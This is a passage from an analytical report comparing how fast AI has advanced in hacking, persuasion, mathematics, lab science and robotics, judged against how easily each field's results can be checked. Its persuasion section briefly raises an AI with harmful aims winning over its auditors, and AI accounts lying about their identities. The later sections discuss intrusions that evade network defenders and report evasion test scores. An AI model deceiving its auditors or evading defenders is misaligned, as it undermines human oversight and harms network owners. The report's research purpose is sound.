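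Altman's post gave no reasons, but Burtell and Woodside (2023) had already offered some in *Artificial Influence*. They pointed out that an AI can write many replies and send the one most likely to work, much as a politician might pick from drafts by a team of speechwriters. It also never tires, has no reputation to protect and can play whatever role suits the listener. Only the first advantage needs anything like a verifier, because the AI has to predict which reply will work.

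### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it with a persuader and then rate it again. Some people would change their rating anyway, so a control group discusses something unrelated. The persuader's effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for where each person started. If both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuaded group ends at 63 and the control group at 51, the effect is 12 points.

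This measures only what people report. A tougher test is to give them money and count how much they donate. Researchers can also ask again later to see whether the change lasted. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained one month after people had talked politics with GPT-4o.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

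*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled people. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The first three covered ten UK policies, such as abolishing the two-child benefit cap and raising the state pension age. The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on facts and evidence. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

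The human persuaders ranged from ordinary crowd workers to champions. One group came from a four-round tournament among 1,154 crowd workers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue about, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

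| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. They then used about 50 percent more checkable facts per conversation, but their gain in persuasion of about one point was within the margin of error. In separate estimates for each persuader, nobody beat the AI. The best individual, a coached debater, moved opinions by 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI did in the same experiments.

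AI's advantage came largely from speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the AI was superhuman at persuading strangers in short text chats, but only when it could write at its own speed.

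The conditions also favored the AI. Debaters and canvassers mostly work by speaking, but here they had to type. They couldn't paste text into the chat window, so they couldn't prepare passages in advance, and they couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage over persuaders who are strangers to the audience may not extend to those the audience knows and trusts.

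In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers worked for a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. The June version of the preprint reports that, compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.4 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 17.2 pence. A November revision gives 6.6 and 21.3 pence. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may reveal little about real donations. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, so its staff normally ask for much larger sums.

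### Why people make a slow verifier

Persuasion is far less suitable for training than hacking by Wei's five properties. The first problem is speed, because the conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes and people can't read and think a thousand times faster. Normann and colleagues' small Linux model made roughly 24,000 practice attempts on chips rented for $121. The same number of 14-minute conversations would take about 5,600 hours of people's time and cost about £67,200 at the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid.

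A developer training an AI to persuade people can run many conversations in parallel, but each one needs a person to take part. A company with a popular chatbot could find people more cheaply by learning from its own users. It would still have to ask them for their opinions before and after each conversation, or guess whether those opinions had changed.

Persuasion results are also noisy. Even with about 1,000 conversations per group, the margin of error in the 2026 experiments was about ±1.5 points, and a single conversation is very weak evidence of the persuader's skill. Hacking environments reduce this noise by giving the model sixteen attempts at identical copies of one system. A person can't unhear an argument, so sixteen attempts at persuasion need sixteen different people, some of whom would have changed their minds anyway.

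Researchers can agree more easily on whether an answer moved from 40 to 55 than on whether the person now believes something different or will act on it. A lasting change is a better target, but it takes even longer to check. If each of the Linux model's 300 adjustments had required waiting a month for a follow-up, its training would have taken 25 years.

Persuasion does offer a more continuous reward than hacking. An eight-point shift in opinion is better than a three-point shift, so a developer can rank attempts that all fell short of a full conversion. A model training on persuasion would therefore seldom have all sixteen attempts score zero, as happens on a hard hacking task.

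### A learned substitute for people

Developers can try to avoid these costs by training a second model, called a learned reward model, to predict how people will react. They can then use its predictions in place of real people's reactions. This is one way to prepare a task so that it is easier to check. Wei notes that such preparation does not always make checking trivial. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, for example, a list of famous ones helps, but somebody may still have to look up an unfamiliar name.

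Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study tried this on a large scale, with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers took 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved, and trained a version of GPT-4o, the reward model, to predict that movement from the conversation so far. At the study's average of nine minutes each, those conversations took about 8,400 hours of people's time. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies on each of its turns and sent the one the reward model scored highest. Over seven turns, the reward model scored at least 84 replies without a person having to judge any of them.

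This is the team of speechwriters that Burtell and Woodside imagined. The persuading model never changed, so this isn't reinforcement learning, but a developer could use the same scores as rewards.

The table compares this with two other changes. All figures are in percentage points, and the first accuracy figure is the difference in the share of checkable claims that a fact-checking model rated accurate.

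| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Open models imitate the most persuasive conversations | +0.26 (within the margin of error) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The reward model raised the effect of a small open model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also think a less restricted version would do better, since theirs chose only among replies that followed the same rhetorical strategy.

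The loss of accuracy seems to be a side effect of packing in more claims. The models that made the most checkable claims persuaded people best, but they also tended to get more of their facts wrong. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasive effect. When the researchers told a large open model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not detectably more persuasive. Nothing in the reward model favored true claims, either. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, which moved opinions by 15.9 points, nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

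Such a reward model is a weaker check than a captured flag. It was trained on conversations with existing models, so it may not recognise a technique that none of them used. If a developer trained a persuader extensively to score well on it, the persuader would probably learn to exploit its mistakes, as models do with faulty verifiers in hacking. To catch this, the developer would have to pay people to test the persuader, whereas in hacking they can run the exploit.

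### What the timing does to the argument

AI matched skilled people at written argument at least as early as it did at hacking. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, won 51.2 percent of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters in *This House Debates AI*, and came sixth among the 21 competitors. Earlier that year, the best models could solve only about a tenth of the Cybench hacking puzzles. AI beat the champion debaters in an experiment in late 2025, several months before Mythos Preview solved most of AISI's expert hacking tasks.

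Learned reward models could explain this if they gave persuasion the easy check it naturally lacks. But the 2026 experiments didn't use one, and only gave commercial models instructions. The companies may still have made those models persuasive by accident. In the later stage of training, they routinely use reward models that predict which replies people will prefer, and people may prefer replies that sound convincing. Differences in this stage gave the newer GPT-4o a 3.5-point gain over the older one. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

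The other possibility is that checkability matters less than the argument claims, and the experiment with the slowed-down AI supports this more directly. A model that has read a vast amount of text can draw on more facts about the pension age than any debater can learn in eight hours, and can type them faster, without needing millions of practice conversations.

Verifier's law can still be true, because the four-step argument also assumed that AI starts at a similar level in each field and faces equally strong human opponents. Neither assumption holds for persuasion by text chat, where AI started at a high level and its human opponents could write only about 34 words a minute.

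The law does suggest that hacking should improve faster from then on, and the figures are consistent with that. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points in the 2025 study. The models in the 2026 study, some of them much more capable, averaged about 12.9. Over roughly the same year, the best score on AISI's expert hacking tasks rose from zero to 73 percent. The comparison is loose because the two persuasion studies used different issues and instructions. There may also be a limit to how far anyone can move a stranger's opinion in 15 minutes, in which case the flat scores reflect that limit more than the models' skill.

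The answer also depends on what counts as persuasion. Linch includes diplomacy, relationship-building, mass campaigns and the creation of new ideologies, and puts current AI between the median person and the median professional. He bases this on how little AI persuasion seems to have changed the world so far, which he trusts more than the experiments. By this broad definition, AI is further along in hacking than in persuasion, since it has found previously unknown flaws in real browsers and operating systems and has no comparable record in persuasion.

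But Linch also thinks that persuasion is measured much less well than hacking, and that experiments may understate it. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote for r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and GPT-4o ranked around the 78th percentile of human writers. When Zurich researchers secretly had GPT-4o post on the forum itself, its accounts reached the 98th percentile of users. Some of those accounts claimed to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, lies that ordinary experiments forbid but a fraudster could use. Still, persuading better than 98 percent of Reddit users is far short of persuading better than the best humans.

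The timing counts against the claim that hacking came before persuasion in general. AI passed the experts in short written arguments before it did in hacking, or at about the same time. It seems further along in hacking if each field includes everything its professionals do, but that is much less certain because nobody has a good test of the wider skill.

### Comparing the danger

A lead of a few points over a champion debater sounds less alarming than a working exploit, partly because the two are measured differently. A hack either gains access to a particular system or fails, whereas an average shift of 12.9 points could mean that most people moved slightly or that a few moved a lot. Hacking results would also be averages if they covered attempts on a thousand companies, and persuasion can be judged as a success or failure when a fraudster tries to get money from one pensioner.

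But the effects of persuasion fade more than those of hacking. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, about five to ten months after most of the conversations. AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effects had faded too. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1, the researchers detected no remaining effect on how much they gave. An intruder can also lose access when a defender patches the flaw, but keeps any data they have already stolen.

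Even short-lived persuasion can affect a one-time decision such as a vote. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those rates, a campaign could win over 20,000 voters for about $1 million to $1.5 million instead of $2 million. If each of them switched from the rival candidate, the margin would change by 40,000 votes, enough to decide a close election even if the campaign persuaded almost no one else.

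That saving is modest compared with the fall in the cost of hacking. Simon thinks the hard part is getting people's attention, and a cheaper persuader doesn't solve that. The experiments paid participants to discuss policy for a quarter of an hour, which few voters do on their own. Hacking a vulnerable server doesn't require anyone to agree to a conversation. A rival candidate can also buy the same AI, which might cancel out much of the effect, although the company that supplies it could then decide which positions it will argue for.

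However, the experiments may miss the ways people are most exposed. They measure one conversation with a stranger, while many people now talk to the same chatbot every day. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last or grow. In an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, a different fear from the one his 2023 post suggests.

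Persuasion can also be part of hacking. A hacker who talks an employee into giving up a password doesn't have to find a flaw in the system, and needs to persuade only that one person, for a few minutes. AISI's simulated networks had no real users, so they didn't test this. Average shifts in opinion about the monarchy are poor evidence of how often it would work. They are also poor evidence of how often an AI with harmful aims could win over its auditors, a case that Hackenburg and colleagues raise.

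## Mathematics, laboratory science and robotics compared with hacking

AI became good at persuasion early even though nobody can check persuasion quickly, which does not fit the four-step argument well. Three other fields help show whether persuasion is an isolated exception. Mathematics is at least as easy to check as hacking, so if the argument is right, AI should surpass people there about as early. Laboratory science and robotics involve physical things that nobody can copy or reset like files, so AI should surpass people there later.

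### How a computer checks mathematics

Some mathematical problems have a single correct answer, such as a number. Once somebody has worked it out, a program can instantly compare a model's answer with it. A proof is harder to check because the same statement can have many correct proofs, and traditionally an expert has to read each one. Mathematicians can now also write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

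Mathematical problems don't need resetting between attempts, and any number of copies of a model can work on one at once. A hacking attempt changes the target machine, so developers need a fresh sandbox each time. Some mathematical problems also offer a continuous reward. Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones, where a tighter fit is always better. Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly proposes solutions and tests them, has made several mathematical advances on problems of this type. Most research mathematics requires a proof, though, and a proof normally passes or fails.

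Lean's weak point is the translation of mathematics into code. The computer checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person has to judge whether that is the statement mathematicians care about. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. A computer accepted the Lean version, but a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen then showed that it doesn't correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If they did, mathematicians who study the paper are learning a different argument from the one the computer checked.

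OpenAI's next claim ran into a worse version of this problem. In October the company said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, and called this part of another Millennium problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the released Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes. If the critic is right, the computer correctly checked a proof of the wrong theorem. CyberGym similarly accepted inputs that crashed the program through a different flaw from the one being tested.

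Translating a proof into formal language also takes time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, by OpenAI's account, its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution. An exploit needs no translation, because the verifier can run it.

### From 5 percent to nearly every problem

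FrontierMath is a set of difficult maths problems with known answers that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to compare models. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, these problems can take experts weeks to solve.

The best score was about 5 percent when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13 percent and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 percent. The outlet noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026.

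Epoch had corrected the problems in June, so the last score isn't strictly comparable with the others. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru, and the main score leaves out the two public ones, so 97.6 percent means 40 of 41. Part of the jump may come from the corrections, since a model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found issues with two of the original problems, and that one of the issues was in its own grading program.

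OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems. If its models had memorised them, they should have done better on those than on the ones Epoch kept private. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found the opposite for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 percent of the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of the 20 it didn't. The difference could be due to chance. Epoch's result gives no sign that GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised the problems, although it can't rule this out for Astra.

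A mathematician who specialises in one area would struggle to match Astra's score, because the problems come from many areas. But those problems all had known answers. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested models on 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from 652 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of them, or 3 percent.

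No person had found any of the solutions on this test, so even a low score means the model did something people hadn't. The same model solved almost every problem with a known answer, but AI still has much further to go on the hard, open ones. Hacking has no test quite like this, because nobody can list undiscovered flaws.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it judged significant, about one family for every eleven problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

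Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also invalidated the other two, according to Retraction Watch. It revised 14 more. These 17 are 2.4 percent of the total, but that is only a minimum error rate because mathematicians had barely begun reading the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

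By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or fixable, but also expects some serious errors among those without a Lean proof. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve as well. Others suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them.

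That suspicion matters for the comparison with people. An AI that solves a problem specialists failed to solve for decades has outdone them, at least on that problem, but solving one that nobody had asked about shows much less, as with the old flaw in FFmpeg. Navier–Stokes clearly belongs in the first group, but it is unclear how many of the 372 families do.

AI is at least as far along in mathematics as in hacking, even after allowing generously for errors and obscure questions. In both fields, it went from almost nothing to near-perfect scores on hard problems with known answers within about a year. In mathematics, it also has a credible claim to a result that the best specialists sought for generations. But a proof about fluids can't be used to break into computers, so hacking is still early among skills that could cause serious harm, though not among skills in general.

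### The part of biology that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check an idea without doing anything physical, while biologists usually can't. OpenAI gives this as a reason why AI's progress has been most visible in mathematics and theoretical physics. But a biologist can do an experiment once and record the result, and a computer can then compare any number of predictions with it, as it would with an answer key.

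AI does very well on questions prepared in this way. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why an experiment went wrong and how to fix it. Leading experts averaged 22 percent on parts of the test, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outscored 94 percent of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), which tests AI systems. At that time, no model could complete any of AISI's expert hacking tasks.

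AI would have surpassed people in biology before hacking if biology consisted only of answering questions, but answering questions well is a poor guide to skill in the laboratory. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems (2026)*, a review of AI agents, describes a test in which models had to design, run and analyse experiments on an atomic-force microscope, which maps surfaces with a fine tip. Models that answered questions well were not reliably good at operating the microscope.

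### A trial with people at the bench

The largest test of whether this knowledge helps in a real laboratory is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive and assembling pieces of DNA. All participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of the time without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

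Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), and they succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

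The trial was less informative than its size suggests. Only nine people succeeded, so it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results. On average, they predicted 27 percent success with AI and 12 percent without. The forecast for the AI group was several times too high.

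The trial also tests how much AI helps beginners, not AI's own skill. A beginner has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and then do the work by hand. On the virology questions, beginners using AI scored 28 percent, about half of what the latest models scored alone. Many participants said YouTube had helped them more than any AI model, perhaps because they could watch someone do the work. The models date from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for those of late 2026.

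Slow verification made the task harder for the beginners. The models often suggested the wrong DNA pieces for the assembly task. To find out, participants had to assemble the DNA, grow it in bacteria, extract it and send it for sequencing, and the sequencing alone took up to 24 hours. A hacking agent that makes a comparable mistake finds out in seconds, when the exploit fails. Over the whole trial, 153 people spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory (an average of 37 four-hour sessions each) and produced nine complete successes.

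A newer trial with stronger models would be more useful, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review published in September, still cites this trial as its evidence on beginners in the laboratory. It contrasts the trial with a study in which AI made beginners 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. The large gap between the two results fits the claim that AI is further ahead where a computer can do the checking, although those tasks also required no manual skill.

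### Laboratories run by machines

If people are the bottleneck, machines could do the experiments. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory in Boston to make a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible in a mixture of cell parts. GPT-5 designed batches of recipes, the laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that after more than 36,000 recipes, the protein cost $422 per gram, compared with the previous record of $698.

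This is an unusually good task for AI by Wei's criteria. Nobody disputes what a gram of protein costs, thousands of reactions can run side by side, and any two recipes can be ranked. But it is slow. The project's six rounds took two months according to Scientific American and six months according to Buntz, so GPT-5 waited on average between ten days and a month for each new set of results. Normann and colleagues' small Linux model finished its 300 rounds in half a day. More robots would allow larger batches but wouldn't make the chemistry go faster.

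People also did a lot of the work. They chose the problem, set the limits and decided where to use GPT-5. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when the team gave GPT-5 data-analysis tools and internet access, which let it read the paper by the group whose record it was trying to beat. The team also improved two of the ingredients in that round. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, so the 40 percent saving can't be credited to GPT-5 alone.

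Success can be harder to verify in an automated laboratory than in a hacking exercise, where a captured flag shows that the attack worked. A-Lab, a robotic system for making inorganic materials, drew attention for the new materials it was said to have produced. In January 2026, its developers published a correction that revised their claims about which materials were new and how well the synthesis had worked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore cites A-Lab as evidence that the parts of such a system can work together, and not for its number of discoveries.

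Most scientists don't work in such laboratories. *Beyond the Desk (2026)* reports that academic groups mostly still handle liquids by hand because robot arms for the task are expensive and inflexible. In spring 2026, the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, asked 300 industry leaders where AI was delivering value. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports that 54 percent named regulatory paperwork and 1 percent named laboratory experiments. That could change, since Ginkgo now lets scientists describe an experiment in plain language and immediately get a price for running it on Ginkgo's machines.

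### Robots and the gap between simulation and reality

A robot that learns by trial and score needs a task, a way to judge each attempt and a way to reset. With a real machine, all of this takes time. If a robot arm knocks over a flask, somebody has to clean up and set out a new one. If each attempt takes two minutes and each reset takes three, one arm can make 288 attempts a day. Matching the small Linux model's rate of about 50,000 a day would take 174 arms working around the clock, with people to clean up after them.

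Developers therefore do much of the training in simulation, where a program calculates how the arm, the flask and the liquid would move. A simulated laboratory resets instantly and can run in thousands of copies. The program can also check exactly whether an attempt succeeded, because it tracks the position of every object. But the calculation never matches reality perfectly. A real gripper slips a little more, a worn joint stops a millimetre short, and a real liquid splashes. A robot can learn movements that work only in simulation, and researchers call the resulting loss of skill the sim-to-real gap. To reduce it, developers often vary friction, lighting and weights at random during training so that the robot learns to cope with a range of conditions.

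Hacking largely avoids this gap between simulation and reality when the target is a single program. A sandbox containing a copy of Firefox runs the real Firefox rather than a simulation of it, so an exploit that works there will usually work on another machine with the same version and settings. Robotics has no equivalent, because nobody can copy a physical scene, such as a flask on a table, the way they can copy software.

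*LabVLA (2026)* describes a model that controls a laboratory robot using camera images and written instructions. Its developers propose four levels of skill, from apprentice to scientist. At the second level, technician, a robot has to follow a written procedure through steps such as pouring, heating and stirring, where a mistake in one step ruins the following ones. The model can carry out several fixed procedures of this kind in simulation.

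LabVLA's results come from simulation, so they don't show how often a real robot would succeed at an unfamiliar task. Its developers call the gap to a real laboratory substantial, because of drifting equipment, varying chemicals, contamination and unanticipated failures. Even a small loss of reliability at each step would compound over a long procedure, as it does over a long hack.

Automated laboratories can succeed without solving this problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a laboratory may be highly integrated but mechanically narrow, which is enough for mixing thousands of recipes. It would not be enough for a robot that had to find the flasks in an unfamiliar laboratory.

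### The six fields side by side

The table sets each field against Wei's five properties. The ratings are rough judgments based on the evidence above and in the earlier sections.

| Field | Objective truth | Fast checking | Scalable checking | Low noise | Continuous reward | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes, for a break-in | Seconds | Yes | Good for flags, weaker for crashes | Rarely | Solves a hardened but undefended network in 12 of 12 runs |
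| Coding | Mostly | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Fair, since tests miss things | Partly, by tests passed | 82 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in April, probably higher now |
| Mathematics | Yes | Instant for answers, hours to formalise a long proof | Yes | Good if the formal statement is the right one | Sometimes | 97.6 percent on problems with known answers, 3 percent on selected open ones |
| Persuasion | Partly | Minutes, or weeks for lasting effects | Only with many people | Poor | Yes | Beats champion debaters in short text chats |
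| Laboratory science | Mostly | Hours to weeks | Only with costly equipment | Fair | Often | Beats experts on written questions, and improves recipes under human direction |
| Robotics | Mostly | Seconds to minutes, plus the reset | Only in simulation | Good in simulation, worse in reality | Sometimes | Carries out some fixed procedures in simulation |

The predicted order holds for five of the six fields. Coding, mathematics and hacking do best on the first three properties, and AI has advanced fastest in those fields. Laboratory science and robotics do worse on speed and scale, and AI is further behind there. Persuasion is the exception, because it scores poorly on almost every property and AI still beat experts at it.

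The fifth property, a continuous reward, seems to matter least. Persuasion and laboratory science offer a more continuous reward than hacking, but AI has not improved as quickly at either. A developer can get around a pass-or-fail reward by starting with easier tasks, but cannot speed up laboratory experiments by making cells grow a thousand times faster.

### Data and money as rival explanations

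These fields differ in how much people have written about them, as well as in how easy the work is to check. People have written down an enormous amount of code, mathematics and argument, and a model learns from all of it before any practice begins. They have written far less about how hard to squeeze a pipette or how a flask feels when it starts to slip. The simple rule that AI does best where people have written the most holds in all six fields, including persuasion, where verifier's law fails.

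But the amount of text doesn't explain the pace of improvement. The amount of mathematical writing in the world did not grow much between July 2025 and September 2026, while the best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5 percent to almost 100. AI improved almost as fast on AISI's expert hacking tasks, while its persuasion scores started high and hardly changed. The amount of text may therefore better explain how well AI does in a field at first, while how easily its work can be checked may better explain how fast it improves.

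Investment could also explain the difference in pace, because AI companies have put a lot of effort into the fields that moved fastest. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and then had its model attempt thousands of open problems. Coding has paying customers, and work on coding also helps with hacking. Far less effort has gone into laboratory robots, which may partly explain their slow progress.

The effect of investment is hard to separate from ease of checking, since companies have good reason to spend where they can see results quickly. Few customers pay for proofs about fluids, for example, so demand can't explain why companies worked so hard on mathematics. They may have done it for prestige, or because models can practise reasoning cheaply when a computer marks the answers. If marking is the reason, then companies invest partly according to how easily they can check results, so the two explanations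 overlap.

Laboratory science would be a better test of how much the speed of checking matters if automated laboratories became cheap and widely available. Companies would then have a reason to invest and a reliable way to check results, but each round of experiments would still take days. If AI improved there as fast as it has in hacking, speed would matter much less than Wei thinks.

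## What practice leaves out when the target is real and defended

AI has improved very quickly at finding flaws and writing exploits, the parts of hacking that a machine can check in seconds. The main objection to the argument is that a real operation requires more. An intruder who wants to spend months inside a company's network also has to go unnoticed, cope with systems that nobody copied for practice, and avoid breaking things. Heelan himself distinguished writing an exploit offline from working inside a live network. If training mostly teaches what is quick to check, AI could become better than anyone at writing exploits and still be poor at carrying out intrusions.

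### What a sandbox leaves out

When an attempt fails in a sandbox, a program resets the machine and the model tries again. A live network can't be reset this way. After one bad move, the defenders may fix the flaw, change the passwords or disconnect the machine, and they will be more alert to the next attempt. A developer therefore can't easily collect a group of sixteen comparable attempts against a real company.

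Small risks of discovery add up over a long operation. Suppose each action on a network has a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm. After 100 actions, an intruder has a 37 percent chance of having raised no alarms. After 1,000 actions, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. In ordinary practice, a model usually earns the same reward for capturing a flag whether it uses 20 commands or 2,000, so it has little reason to use fewer.

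An intruder may not know that the defenders have noticed. Defenders who see something odd on Monday may watch quietly until Thursday to learn what the intruder is after. If the intruder takes a file on Tuesday, that looks like a success, although the operation has already failed. The intruder learns the true outcome days late or never, and according to Wei, slow and noisy feedback makes a task hard to train on.

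Unfamiliar systems are also harder to attack. A developer can put the real Firefox in a sandbox for practice, but not a company network it has never had access to. Normann and colleagues' small Linux model did far worse on the one kind of mistake it hadn't practised exploiting.

Damage has no consequences in a sandbox, and where the verifier checks for a crash, breaking the program is the goal. Crashing a hospital's server could harm patients and would bring somebody to look at the machine. A spy would try hard to avoid that, while an extortionist might not mind. Developers can subtract points for damage during training, but they have to decide in advance what counts as damage.

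AISI ran into most of these gaps early. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that capture-the-flag tasks mostly run on Linux servers, in a handful of containers that can all connect to one another. They contain few red herrings, and they check whether the agent found a string, not whether it could get data out of the network. Much of the work in a real intrusion is tedious exploration, which puzzle writers leave out because no player would enjoy it. Ghanem found it very hard to get tasks with good defensive monitoring, although avoiding detection was probably the first ability he would have wanted to test.

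Realistic ranges are rare because they need firewalls, several operating systems and a coherent trail of information across the network, and the people who can build all this are busy defending real networks, as Ghanem thinks they probably should be. The ranges on the market are mostly for training people, and they tend to restrict what the trainee can do so that the exercise teaches one lesson.

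AISI's later ranges closed many of these gaps, but the most important one remained, because nobody responded to the intruder even in Zero Energy. In May 2026 AISI cautioned that its results did not show how AI would perform "against defended enterprise systems", according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders.

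### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest of Irregular's three test suites, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model gets a goal that Irregular can verify, but nobody has planted a flaw or laid out a route to the goal. The second suite, Irregular's CyScenarioBench, tests multi-stage operations. The third has 22 short tasks of three kinds, including evasion.

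| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: challenges solved, of 226 | 34 | 86 |
| – Easy | 14% | 63% |
| – Medium | 15% | 30% |
| – Hard | 17% | 39% |
| – Elite | 0 | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench: average success | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

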